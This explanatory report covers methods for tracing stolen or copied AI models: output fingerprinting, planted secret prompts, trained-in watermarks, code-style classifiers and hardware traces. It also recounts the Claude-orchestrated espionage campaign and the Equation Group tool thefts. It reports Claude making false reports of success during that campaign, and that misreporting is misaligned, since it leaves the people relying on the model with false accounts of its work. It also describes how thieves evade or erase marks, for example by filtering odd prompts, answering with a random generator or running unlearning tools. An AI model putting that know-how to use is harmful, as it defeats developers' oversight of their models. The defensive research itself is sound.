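A newer method can often identify a model from its answer to a single question. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 models to write 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 "by first instinct". Models favour certain numbers, and their choices depend on the numbers they have just written. A classifier trained on these patterns identified the model from one answer 92.72% of the time and from five answers 97.39% of the time. With four or more answers, it always identified the model's family correctly. The 51 models included recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whereas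 most fingerprinting studies use small open-weight models.

But the classifier always picks one of the 51 names, so it will confidently misidentify any model that isn't on the list. The reported accuracy does not include such cases. The researchers also did not measure whether the habits survive deliberate fine-tuning. A developer could make the method more useful for finding a stolen copy by adding its own unreleased model to the list. But an operator who suspected a test could evade it by having a random number generator answer the question.

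### Comparing whole distributions of answers

A model often gives different answers to the same question. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare how often each answer appears, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(P, Q) = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

P and Q are the two models' distributions of answers. S(P, Q) is the expected similarity between one random answer from P and one from Q, while S(P, P) and S(Q, Q) compare two random answers from the same model. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. (Some researchers take the square root and call that MMD.)

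For example, suppose the similarity of two answers is 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise, as in *AgentProv* (2026). Models P and Q each have to name a colour. P outputs red 70% of the time and blue 30%, and Q outputs red 40% and blue 60%.

- Two answers from P agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.
- Two answers from Q agree with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52.
- One answer from each agree with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46.

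The MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. Investigators have only samples of the models' answers, which differ a little even if the models are the same. They can pool all the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate the MMD. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original one.

Long answers are rarely identical, so Gao and colleagues compare two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token. With about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, their test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77% of the time, with a false positive rate of 5%. They also found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave different answers from Meta's published weights.

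But the test is too sensitive to reveal ancestry. More than half the time, it detected a change when the researchers had fine-tuned Llama 3 on only 1,000 examples. If a thief did the same to a stolen model, the test would often correctly report that it differs from the original. A small p-value here means that the two models' answers differ, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' test it means that the models are related, so an investigator who confuses the two tests will reach the opposite conclusion.

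Shao and colleagues instead estimate a model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with its input, by making small changes to a question and observing how the answer changes. They argue that the gradient contains more information about the weights than the answer does, though their proof covers only a single simplified unit.

The ZeroPrint method begins with two unfinished pieces of code and makes four variants of each by replacing words with similar ones. The model completes each of the ten pieces 20 times. Another program turns every prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and a regression estimates how changes in the prompts affect the answers. The estimated pattern is the fingerprint. All three methods tested missed most related models, but ZeroPrint did modestly better, catching 37% compared with 33% for MMD and 25% for LLMmap.

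### Which fingerprints survive a disguise?

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) tested several methods on 154 versions of models that handle both images and text. Some were fine-tuned, and others were quantized (stored with less precise weights), merged with other models or pruned (stripped of some weights). The table shows the percentage of altered copies each method caught at a 1% false positive rate. HuRef compares combinations of weights that shuffling does not change, and AttnPrint, the researchers' own method, compares how strongly the words in a prompt draw on different parts of an image.

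| Method | Access needed | Fine-tuned | Quantized | Merged | Pruned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Weights | 87% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 0% |
| REEF | Activations | 58% | 42% | 75% | 63% | 0% |
| AttnPrint | Internal attention | 95% | 100% | 100% | 94% | Not given |
| LLMmap | Text | 34% | 33% | 25% | 32% | 2% |
| MMD | Text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of these groups were small, so a difference of a few points means little. Unsurprisingly, AttnPrint did best in a comparison by its own inventors, just as ZeroPrint did in theirs. But the gap between methods that use the model's internals and methods that use only its text output is too large to explain by small groups or by who ran the comparison, and Shao and colleagues found a similar gap.

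Models with a common ancestor were also hard to tell apart. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B come from different developers, but both contain the language model Qwen3-8B, and HuRef gave them a similarity of 0.97. Huang and colleagues treat this as confusion because the finished models differ, but the match would be correct for an investigator tracing the language weights.

None of the methods in the table worked well against distillation. Huang and colleagues therefore made a separate test, DistillTrace, which measures how probable the suspect's answers are under the original model. It does the same for answers from unrelated reference models, so that the suspect is not flagged just because the questions were easy. If the original consistently assigns higher probability to the suspect's answers than to the reference models' answers, the p-value is small.

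DistillTrace detected 33% of distilled models at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 10% when the suspect model generated text with different sampling settings. The 64 distilled models were small, and the researchers knew roughly which subjects the distillation had covered. The test might also produce a small p-value if the original and suspect models had trained on the same unusual textbooks and the reference models had not. Even a correct result could not show whether the suspect's maker got the original model's answers through ordinary accounts or from a stolen copy.

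### A model that calls itself Claude

A chatbot's statement that it is another developer's model is weak evidence of theft, though people often take it as proof. Many models give the wrong origin for themselves. Pasquini and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, Google's Gemma-7b-it as LaMBDA or ChatBox, and that Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. Only one of the models they tested gave its exact version correctly.

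A model learns claims about its identity from its training data. Its developer may have distilled another model without removing that model's name from the answers, or the data may contain conversations that other people had with ChatGPT and posted online. An operator can also tell a model to use any name. If a Chinese chatbot says that it is Claude, distillation is a reasonable suspicion, but stolen weights are only one of several other possibilities, and a competent thief would remove the name anyway.

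A wrong answer about who created a model can still help to identify it, if the model gives that answer reliably. Among Pasquini and colleagues' questions about identity, "Who created you?" drew the most consistent answers.

### Three public disputes

In May 2024 three students, two of them at Stanford, released Llama 3-V, an image-and-text model that they presented as their own. The developers of MiniCPM-V, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, noticed that Llama 3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo strips. They had trained their own model to do this on unpublished scans, and the two models made similar mistakes. Two of the students apologised, and the team withdrew Llama 3-V.

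This was unusually good evidence for a case based largely on a model's answers. The students' model could not have learned the skill from public training data, and it could have learned it through distillation only if the students had thought to ask MiniCPM-V about bamboo strips. A frontier developer could look for similar evidence by asking a suspect model about obscure material found only in the developer's own training data.

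The leaked Mistral model that RAND counts among its precedents first appeared under the name Miqu. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model, which Mistral had built from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later tested Miqu against Llama 2-70B and got a p-value too small for the computer to represent, while two unrelated models of the same size gave 0.57 and 0.54. The result matched what Mistral had already admitted, but the test could not have shown who leaked the file.

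The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is less clear. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) argued that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parts for each token, and developers can make one by duplicating layers of an ordinary model. The paper reported that the weights in the two models' layers had remarkably similar distributions, while two of Alibaba's own models differed much more from each other. Qwen2.5-14B was free to download and modify, so the paper accused Huawei of passing off somebody else's work, not of stealing secret weights.

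In July 2025, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had made Pangu by further training another company's model. It said it had developed Pangu itself, trained it on Huawei's own chips, and followed the licences of the open-source code it used. No court or independent laboratory appears to have settled the matter.

The similarity needs an explanation, but it does not prove the accusation. One pair of Alibaba models is little evidence of how much unrelated models usually differ. Huang and colleagues tested a similar method, which compares how widely the weights spread in each layer. It gave a similarity of 0.995 for two models built on Mistral language models with 7 billion and 12 billion weights. If Mistral trained those base models separately, the result was a false positive.

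It is also unclear how a fingerprint could have survived Pangu's training. Huawei says it used 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many as in Zhu and colleagues' longest fine-tuning test. The accusers conclude that the fingerprint survives even this much training, but this assumes that Pangu was derived from the other company's model, which is what they set out to prove. Both companies have published their models' weights, so anyone could still check the accusation with Zhu and colleagues' test for models of different architectures.

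## Can a developer plant a mark that exposes a stolen copy?

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu would be easier to settle if Alibaba had hidden a mark in its model. Such a mark, called a planted fingerprint, is a secret response or statistical trait that a developer trains into a model to recognise copies. The mark is in the weights, so a thief who copies them also copies the mark. Researchers have shown that this works on small models, and some kinds of mark can help to tell theft from distillation. But the developer has to plant the mark before the theft, keep it secret, and find a way to query the suspect model.

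### Ten secret prompts and a hedgehog

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) was an early demonstration on chatbot-style models. It had four steps.

1. Choose the secrets. The researchers wrote ten prompts, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The expected reply to all ten was the Japanese word for hedgehog.
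2. Train them in. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the ten prompts and replies, along with 50 ordinary examples to stop it from producing nonsense. This took less than a minute on one chip for a model with 13 billion weights.
3. Check that nothing else has changed. The marked models did about as well as the originals on 24 standard tests, and ordinary prompts never produced the secret reply.
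4. Question the suspect model. The developer sends the secret prompts and counts the hedgehogs.

With the first version that needed only text answers, ten of the eleven marked models gave the secret reply to only 32% to 44% of the prompts after further fine-tuning on ordinary data. The researchers then put the secrets inside a more natural dialogue and trained the models only on the reply. This raised the rate to between 75% and 100% on the four models they tried. Another version scored 100% on all eleven models, but it requires part of the suspect model's weights, so it cannot be used on a rival's model that is available only as a chatbot.

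Later tests of the text-only version were much less encouraging. In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) found that fine-tuning completely erased the mark from Llama 2 and Llama 3, though 75% to 100% of it survived in a Mistral model. They made fewer passes over the training data than the original researchers had, so heavier fine-tuning probably doesn't explain why their results were worse. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) also reported 0% for both Llama models, but this is not independent confirmation, because the two papers share a lead author and many identical figures for older methods. Both papers also promote a rival method.

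### How likely is a match by chance?

Suppose an unrelated model has a chance c of giving the expected reply to one secret prompt. If the k prompts are independent, the chance that it matches all of them is c to the power k. Even with c at 10%, which seems far too high for a reply like "hedgehog", an unrelated model would match ten out of ten once in ten billion tries. Fine-tuning a stolen copy may erase a few replies, so a developer might accept eight matches as enough. An unrelated model has about a one in 2.7 million chance of matching at least eight.

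But the ten prompts in Instructional Fingerprinting are not independent, because they look alike and have the same reply. Suppose one unrelated model in 10,000 has a habit of answering gibberish with "hedgehog". Then the chance that an unrelated model matches all ten prompts is at least one in 10,000, and adding more prompts of the same kind can't bring it below that. None of the eleven models gave the secret reply before the researchers planted the mark. That is reassuring, but a sample of eleven can only rule out, with 95% confidence, a habit shared by more than about a quarter of all models.

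Using a separate random reply for each prompt would make the matches closer to independent. Chain&Hash, another method, uses randomly chosen replies, but Xu, Han and Xing found that none of the four models they tested still gave those replies after fine-tuning.

### Looking for memorised text

EverTracer has no secret reply. The developer fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary texts, such as news articles, until it has memorised them. The developer then tests whether a suspect model finds those exact texts unusually probable. For each text, the test makes ten variants by replacing some of the words, and calculates:

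V(x) = log p(x) − average log p(variants of x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the original text. A memorised text is much more probable than its variants, so V is high. Some texts are simply predictable, so the developer also calculates V for a reference model trained on 1,000 other texts from the same source, and subtracts it from the suspect's V. (The paper prints the formula for V with its signs reversed, which would give memorised texts the lowest scores, although the test looks for high ones.)

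On fine-tuned copies of Llama 2, the test recognised 76% to 79% of the marked texts when it used the reference model, but only 12% to 16% without it.

Xu, Han and Xing set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged at most 5% of texts that the model had not memorised. The test recognised 97% to 100% of the marked texts in newly marked models, and 15% to 98% after fine-tuning. The 5% rate applies to each text, not to the whole model, so an unmarked model should trigger about five false alarms in 100 texts, and even 15 would be suspicious. If the texts are independent, an unmarked model would trigger 15 or more only about once in 7,000 tests of 100 texts each.

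The catch is that EverTracer needs the probability of each token, which an operator can withhold.

### An invented family

KinGuard works with text alone. Xu, Tian and colleagues wrote more than 300 short narratives and trained models on them. The narratives describe six invented people in two related families, with details such as jobs, habits and favourite foods. To test a suspect model, they give it the first half of a narrative and count how many word sequences its continuation shares with the real second half. They do the same with control texts that the marked model never trained on.

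The result, called the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen fingerprint text scores higher than a randomly chosen control text. A model that has never seen the narratives should have an AUC of about 50%, and an unmarked Llama 2 had 55%. Newly marked models had 100%, and fine-tuned ones had 62% to 100%.

The paper misleads by calling this number a "success rate" and printing it next to the rates for other methods. A score of 62% does not mean that the model completed 62% of the narratives, and it is only seven points higher than the unmarked Llama 2's score. To know whether such a score justifies an accusation, a developer would have to test many unmarked models, set a threshold and measure how often those models exceed it. The paper does not report this false positive rate.

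| Method | What the tester needs | Newly marked model | False positives | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting, text version | Text answers | 100% of prompts | None in 11 unmarked models | 75–100% in the original paper; 0–100% in later tests |
| Instructional Fingerprinting, weights version | Part of the weights | 100% of prompts | None in 11 unmarked models | 100% of prompts |
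| EverTracer | Token probabilities | 97–100% of texts | At most 5% of texts | 15–98% of texts |
| KinGuard | Text answers | AUC of 100% | Not given; one unmarked model had an AUC of 55% | AUC of 62–100% |

All the models in these experiments had 13 billion weights or fewer. A frontier model might memorise a mark more easily, but a state could fine-tune its copy much more heavily than was done here.

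### Does a match prove that someone stole the weights?

A distilled model should rarely learn the arbitrary replies that a developer plants for secret prompts, because a distiller who doesn't know the prompts has no reason to send them. This is an inference, not an experimental result, but it seems fairly safe for gibberish prompts. If a suspect model gives the planted reply, such as "hedgehog", to most of them, copied weights are a much better explanation than distillation.

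Invented facts are weaker evidence of weight theft, because a model can learn them from text without anyone copying the weights. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that models memorised passages about made-up entities placed in their training data. A marked model might mention KinGuard's families in ordinary answers, or somebody might post the narratives online, and another model could then be trained on that text. Before accusing anyone, the developer should search its own logs and the internet for the invented names.

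Developers who want a mark that does pass to distilled models can use a text watermark, a statistical bias in a model's answers. In one common scheme, before each new token, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can check for this bias by counting the green tokens.

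*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark's bias. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes this research, the test for these traces gave a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, calculate a cautious p-value for a suspect model:

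p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here n is the number of tokens tested, each in a different context, g is the share that are green, and γ is the share expected by chance. If half the vocabulary is green at each step and the developer tests 10,000 tokens, p is about 0.0003 when 52% of them are green. When 51% are green, p is about 0.14, which is almost no evidence. Detecting a weak bias therefore takes many questions.

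A stronger bias is easier to detect but makes the answers worse. Xu, Robey and colleagues reduce this loss of quality by using a small stand-in model to predict which green tokens a student would learn most readily. At equal accuracy on school mathematics problems, their method gave stronger evidence of copying than the ordinary watermark, with a p-value of 0.01 compared with 0.09. But in one experiment with strong watermarks, the original model solved only 52% of the problems with their method and 47% with the ordinary one, a level of accuracy few customers would pay for. The researchers suggest watermarking only the answers to suspected distillers, which requires the developer to spot them first. The trace also fades if the distiller adds unmarked text, and *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models can lose a learned watermark after fine-tuning on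 normal text.

A stolen copy normally doesn't produce this watermark. The developer's software adds the bias by changing the odds while the model writes, so a thief who runs the weights with other software gets unmarked text. Secret prompts and text watermarks therefore point to different kinds of illicit acquisition.

| Secret prompts work | Text watermark present | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
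| Yes | No | The suspect model is a copy of the weights |
| No | Yes | Its maker trained it on the developer's answers |
| Yes | Yes | Its maker copied the weights and also trained on the developer's answers |
| No | No | It is unrelated, its maker removed the marks, or its maker distilled it from a stolen copy |

Distillation from a stolen copy is a serious gap, and it also defeats a comparison of weights. A developer could narrow the gap by training the watermark into the weights. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* showed that models can learn to produce watermarked text without special software. A stolen copy would then produce watermarked text too, and might pass the watermark on to a model distilled from it. But the developer could no longer tell from the watermark alone whether the rival had stolen the weights or only used the chatbot.

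### Can a thief remove the mark?

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten recent fingerprinting schemes against a thief who offers a stolen model to the public and knows how the scheme works but not the developer's secrets. Every fingerprint check failed in eight of the schemes, and 94% and 65% of checks failed in the other two. The models remained useful to ordinary customers.

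The thief could exploit two common weaknesses in that many secret prompts look unlike anything a customer would write, and marked models are often abnormally confident about their secret replies. Xu, Han and Xing measured how unusual the prompts were using perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model predicts less well. Instructional Fingerprinting's prompts scored 1,048, compared with 48 and 166 for two sets of ordinary instructions. EverTracer's texts scored 22 to 38 and KinGuard's about 15, so an operator would find them harder to filter out.

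A thief can also try to remove the mark from the weights. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MEraser*, report erasing secret-prompt marks while preserving the models' performance. Xu, Han and Xing say it is unclear whether EverTracer's marks would survive this treatment.

Some newer marks are designed to be harder for the operator to find. In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to forget the answers to selected questions, then test for those gaps. They report that the method recognised every marked model and still worked after moderate fine-tuning. The gaps are probably harder to notice than an unusual reply, but determined thieves have not yet had much time to attack the method.

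Because the mark is so easy to remove, a failed test is only weak evidence that a capable state has not stolen the model. A successful test is still strong evidence of theft, provided the developer chose the secrets before seeing the suspect model.

### Can an accuser fake a match?

A dishonest developer could choose a prompt that many models answer the same way, then present the answer as its secret mark. "Instructional Fingerprinting" acknowledges that such a claim would be hard to refute and proposes that developers register their secret marks with a trusted third party before releasing a model.

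Registering a fingerprint does not by itself prove that a matching model was stolen. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) studied how a malicious accuser could claim ownership of an independently trained model. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes an accuser who registers a fingerprint made to match other developers' models too, then claims models that appear later. It found three existing methods vulnerable to this. Those methods looked for inherent fingerprints, but a planted one has the same problem if its registered prompts are too general. A neutral examiner should therefore try the prompts on many unrelated models before trying them on the suspect model.

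A developer that doesn't want to give anyone its secret prompts and replies in advance could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from them. The hash doesn't reveal the prompts and replies, but it lets the developer prove later that it hasn't changed them. This would be useful in a dispute between states, which are unlikely to trust the same registrar.

Someone could also frame an innocent company by planting a real mark in its model. Instructional Fingerprinting's weights version planted three sets of secrets in one Llama 2 model, one after another, and all three still worked after fine-tuning. Anyone who learned a developer's secrets could in principle add them to an open-weight model and publish the result under a false name. Investigators therefore need to establish where their copy of the suspect model came from. If they downloaded it from an anonymous account, a match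 is poor evidence against the company named on the model.

### Keeping the secrets useful

Each important version of a model needs its own mark. If the public release and its unreleased successor both reply "hedgehog", a match does not show which one the rival holds. A fine-tuned successor may inherit the old mark, so the developer should record which combination of marks belongs to which version. It should also mark snapshots saved partway through training. It is too late to mark versions already in circulation, so for those the developer has to rely on inherent fingerprints, which need no preparation, as Shao and colleagues point out.

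Using a different mark for each copy can also help trace a leak. If Mistral had marked each early customer's copy differently, it could have queried Miqu to find out whose copy had reached the internet. This would work less well inside a company, where hundreds of employees may use the same file.

The secrets need better protection than the weights, because a disloyal employee who can copy both can test whether the mark is gone before handing over the model. Few people need to know the secrets, and the engineers who run the model every day do not.

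Testing also uses up the secret prompts, because the operator of a suspect chatbot can record every prompt, notice the strange ones and block them. A developer should therefore plant more prompts than it expects to need, send only a few at a time from accounts that look ordinary, and keep the rest for an independent examiner. If the first few match, the developer must decide whether further testing is worth the risk that the operator will notice.

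Even this is possible only if the rival lets outsiders use the model. On a closed network, a perfect mark could go undetected for years because no outsider could send the query that reveals it.

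## What traces remain if the copy is only used in secret?

A state that keeps a stolen model on a closed network will still want to use what the model produces. Phishing emails (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files), malicious programs and propaganda have to leave the network to reach their targets, so investigators can collect them. Investigators can sometimes tell that AI helped make this material, but rarely which model, and even a correct identification is weak evidence of theft if anyone can use that model.

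### One espionage campaign, with and without the logs

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows how much a developer can see when a state uses its service. A Chinese state-sponsored group had Claude attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The attackers' software split each intrusion into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing and using a program to exploit it. A human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

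Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. If the group had used a stolen copy of Claude instead, most of Anthropic's evidence would not have existed.

| Evidence | If the attackers had used a stolen copy |
|---|---|
| The accounts behind the attack | Gone |
| The name of the model | Gone, unless the attackers left it in their tools |
| The attackers' instructions, including their story that they were testing defences for security firms | Gone; a copy without refusals would not need the story |
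| The request rate, which reached several per second | Gone, though victims might notice bursts of activity |
| The estimate that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work | Gone; victims see commands, not who chose them |
| The list of targets | Gone; each victim knows only about itself |
| Claude's false reports of success, such as passwords that did not work | Mostly gone; failed logins might remain in victims' records |
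| Scans, logins and stolen data on the victims' machines | Still there, if the victims kept records |

The victims would also have lost the warning from Anthropic, which spent ten days tracing the campaign, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations. Without it, each victim would have had to discover its own intrusion, and someone would have had to connect the separate cases. The attackers relied mostly on free, publicly available security-testing tools, so investigators would have had little unusual software to help them make that connection.

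A government that broke into the attackers' server might learn more, because Claude wrote detailed notes on each stage of the campaign. But Dream examined the attackers' tool in the Taiwan case and still could not identify the model.

### What different products could reveal

| Product | What could point to AI | What could point to one model | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | Teaching comments, invented details, textbook layout | A structure typical of that model's programs | A tidy programmer, copied code or a similar model |
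| Phishing text | Fluent, personal messages in many languages | Habits of phrasing that recur across many messages | Good translators, templates or an ordinary chatbot |
| Propaganda | Many different articles in a short time | The same habits, with far more text to measure | A large staff or an open-weight model |
| New software flaws | A sudden run of discoveries | Flaws that this model finds and others miss | Skilled researchers or a purchase from a broker |
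| Speed and number of operations | Quick, varied responses to many victims at once | Almost nothing | Scripts, more staff or any capable model |

### Malicious code

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it had found attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. The criminals' script could get round two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. It contained long explanatory comments, an invented severity score and a neat, textbook-like layout. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped. It did not name the model, but said it did not think it was Gemini.

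States are not always careful enough to delete such comments. Google also examined malware from suspected Russian attacks on Ukrainian organisations. Comments in the malware marked the blocks of code that did nothing and were probably there as camouflage.

Investigators can also look at how a program is built. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 programs from 20 models and trained a classifier to name the model that wrote each one. They also tested it on programs in which software had shortened the names, and on programs that software had scrambled and then partly restored.

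| Condition of the program | Correct among 5 GPT models | Correct among 10 models | Correct among 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8% | 93.6% | 86.0% |
| Names shortened | 90.0% | 89.7% | 83.6% |
| Scrambled, then partly restored | 89.9% | 89.8% | 79.9% |

Slower, more precise training raised the figure for original programs from 20 models to 88.5%. An earlier study of C code, *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), identified the correct model about 95% of the time with five models. These are good results for programs whose authors were not trying to hide. Tihanyi and colleagues did not test deliberate imitation of another model's style or a rewrite of the program's logic.

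With an error rate of 11.5%, the classifier would wrongly assign only about six in every 1,000 programs by other models to any particular model if its mistakes were spread evenly. But among the GPT models, it mostly confused closely related ones. If a rival had stolen an unreleased model, the most likely false match would therefore be code from the same developer's public model, which thousands of innocent and guilty people use.

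Like Meng and colleagues' number test, the classifier always picks a model from its list, so the developer would have to add examples of code written by its unreleased model. A match would be worth investigating because outsiders should have no access to that model, but a model distilled from it might write similar code.

### Phishing and propaganda

Short text is harder to trace than code. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites research showing that model families differ consistently in grammar and rhetoric, and that classifiers can reliably tell AI writing from human writing even in short samples. But identifying which model wrote an email is harder than detecting that AI wrote it. Published error rates for identifying the model behind a short email are hard to find, especially if someone has edited or translated the email. Tests that query a model do not help here, because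 the investigator cannot choose the prompt.

Propaganda gives investigators more text. CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, runs AI models on its own servers, as someone using a stolen model would. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) concluded that the network was probably using two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama-3-8b. Those models are open-weight, so any analyst can generate articles with them for comparison, which outside analysts could not do with an unreleased model.

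A developer could improve its chances of recognizing text from a stolen copy by training a watermark into the weights of its unreleased model, so that the model favors certain "green" tokens. Suppose half the tokens would be green by chance, but 60% are green in a 200-token phishing email. The formula that Xu, Robey and colleagues use gives a p-value of about 0.02 for that email, which is weak evidence if investigators are checking thousands of emails. Combining ten such emails gives a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, assuming that they don't repeat one another and that nobody has reworded them.

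Even a developer with logs of a model's use can struggle to connect the model's text to a campaign. Google saw propagandists use Gemini to help write articles but had not found the results in public.

### New flaws and faster attacks

The flaw in Google's zero-day case was a logic error in which a programmer had written an exception that contradicted the login rules. Google says ordinary scanning tools are poor at finding such errors and frontier models are good at it. If a rival suddenly began exploiting many flaws of this kind, analysts could reasonably suspect that it was using AI.

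To test whether its own model was responsible, a developer could have that model and several public ones look for flaws in the same software, using the versions that existed before the attacks. If only the unreleased model regularly found the flaws used in the attacks, that would be some evidence that the rival had it, but the rival might also have found them with a good model of its own or good researchers.

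Speed is even less specific evidence. If an intruder responds to an error message with a suitable new command within a second, the victim can reasonably suspect AI, but a flood of identical login attempts could come from a simple script. Counting simultaneous operations requires many victims to share their records, and investigators may mistake several groups using the same free tools for one busy group.

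A fast, skilful campaign does not have to come from a state either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation. Anyone can download software such as PentAGI, which reproduces much of the system that the espionage group built in 2025. In about 34 hours, criminals suspected of links to the ShinyHunters gang took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' accounts, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

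Defenders might also notice malware that changes whenever security software learns to recognise it. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether its malware was being detected and rebuild it until it no longer was. Anthropic knew how the group did this because the group used Claude. To defenders who saw only the malware changing, the pattern would suggest automation, but they couldn't tell from it whose model was being used.

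### How analysts recognised two stolen cyberweapons

States have already used each other's stolen hacking tools, and outside analysts took years to notice. The two best-documented cases involve the Equation Group, the name security companies use for hackers widely believed to work for the NSA. An unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published many of the Equation Group's tools in April 2017.

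*Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the security company Symantec, found that the hacking group Buckeye, which CBS News describes as linked to China, had used Equation Group tools before the Shadow Brokers leak. The first known attack was on 31 March 2016, against a target in Hong Kong. The attackers installed a version of DoublePulsar, a program that gives hackers continued access to a computer. Symantec could recognise it because the Shadow Brokers had published another version. Buckeye's version worked on newer editions of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise, which suggested it did not come from the leak.

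Symantec's report came about three years after the first known attack, and the company still did not know how Buckeye had got the tools. It thought the group might have rebuilt them from network traffic captured during an Equation Group attack. Symantec also did not know who kept using the tools after Buckeye had apparently disappeared. That use continued until at least September 2018.

The second case took even longer to uncover. APT31, a Chinese hacking group, had used an exploit since at least 2015. Lockheed Martin's security team caught it, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, but observers at the time took the exploit for a Chinese invention. In *The Story of Jian* (February 2021), Itkin and Cohen of the security company Check Point showed that APT31 had copied it from an Equation Group exploit called EpMe.

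Analysts searched for other programs that contained an unusual table of settings from Jian, which led them to files from the Shadow Brokers leak. Two groups can find the same flaw independently, which researchers call a bug collision, so the analysts compared details unrelated to the flaw. Jian and the leaked exploit both arranged their data in memory in the same way, named a window "h", and used the same two characters, which make no sense together in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

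Other details indicated that APT31 had copied the Equation Group's exploit. Equation Group exploits had used the window name "h" since 2008. Jian also contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The Equation Group had a reason to include that code, because EpMe shared parts with another of its exploits that did work on Windows 2000. APT31 had apparently copied the code without understanding what it was for.

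A model's output rarely provides evidence this good. An exploit has to reach the victim's computer to work, so each use may give somebody a copy of the tool, including any pointless details its authors left in. A stolen model can stay on its operator's computers while victims receive only its output, which can differ each time. Tihanyi and colleagues compared pairs of programs written by GPT-5 and found a median overlap in wording of only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical.

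Check Point and Symantec also needed the leaked originals for comparison. The developer of a stolen model has the original but would need the copy on the rival's machines to compare the two.

### Mistakes that could expose a hidden copy

A state that hides its own model can still reveal it by using someone else's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described a wider operation with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models that OpenAI could not observe because they ran on the operators' own machines.

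These were mostly Chinese models, and nothing in the case suggests theft. A user of a stolen copy could make the same mistake, though someone with an excellent private model has less reason to use ChatGPT for paperwork.

Investigators would learn more if a state made the mistake of deploying malware that consults the stolen model while it runs. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends a description of the screen to Google's Gemini and follows the instructions that come back. Google Threat Intelligence Group found the exact model name, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, in the program's requests. Malware that relied on a stolen copy would need the address of a server that could pass questions to the copy. Investigators who found that address might be able to question the copy themselves, including with any secret prompts its developer had planted. A careful state can avoid this by keeping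 the model on its own network and sending out only finished commands.

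## What do chips, electricity and data centres reveal?

Running a stolen model on a private network hides its answers but not the machines it runs on. The model needs chips, which use electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat that has to leave the building. Defenders can look for the chips, the electricity use and the heat without querying the model.

Most public research on the subject is about how states in a treaty could catch each other secretly training large models. A thief does not need to train the stolen model, and so skips the most visible part of AI development.

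### How much hardware does one copy need?

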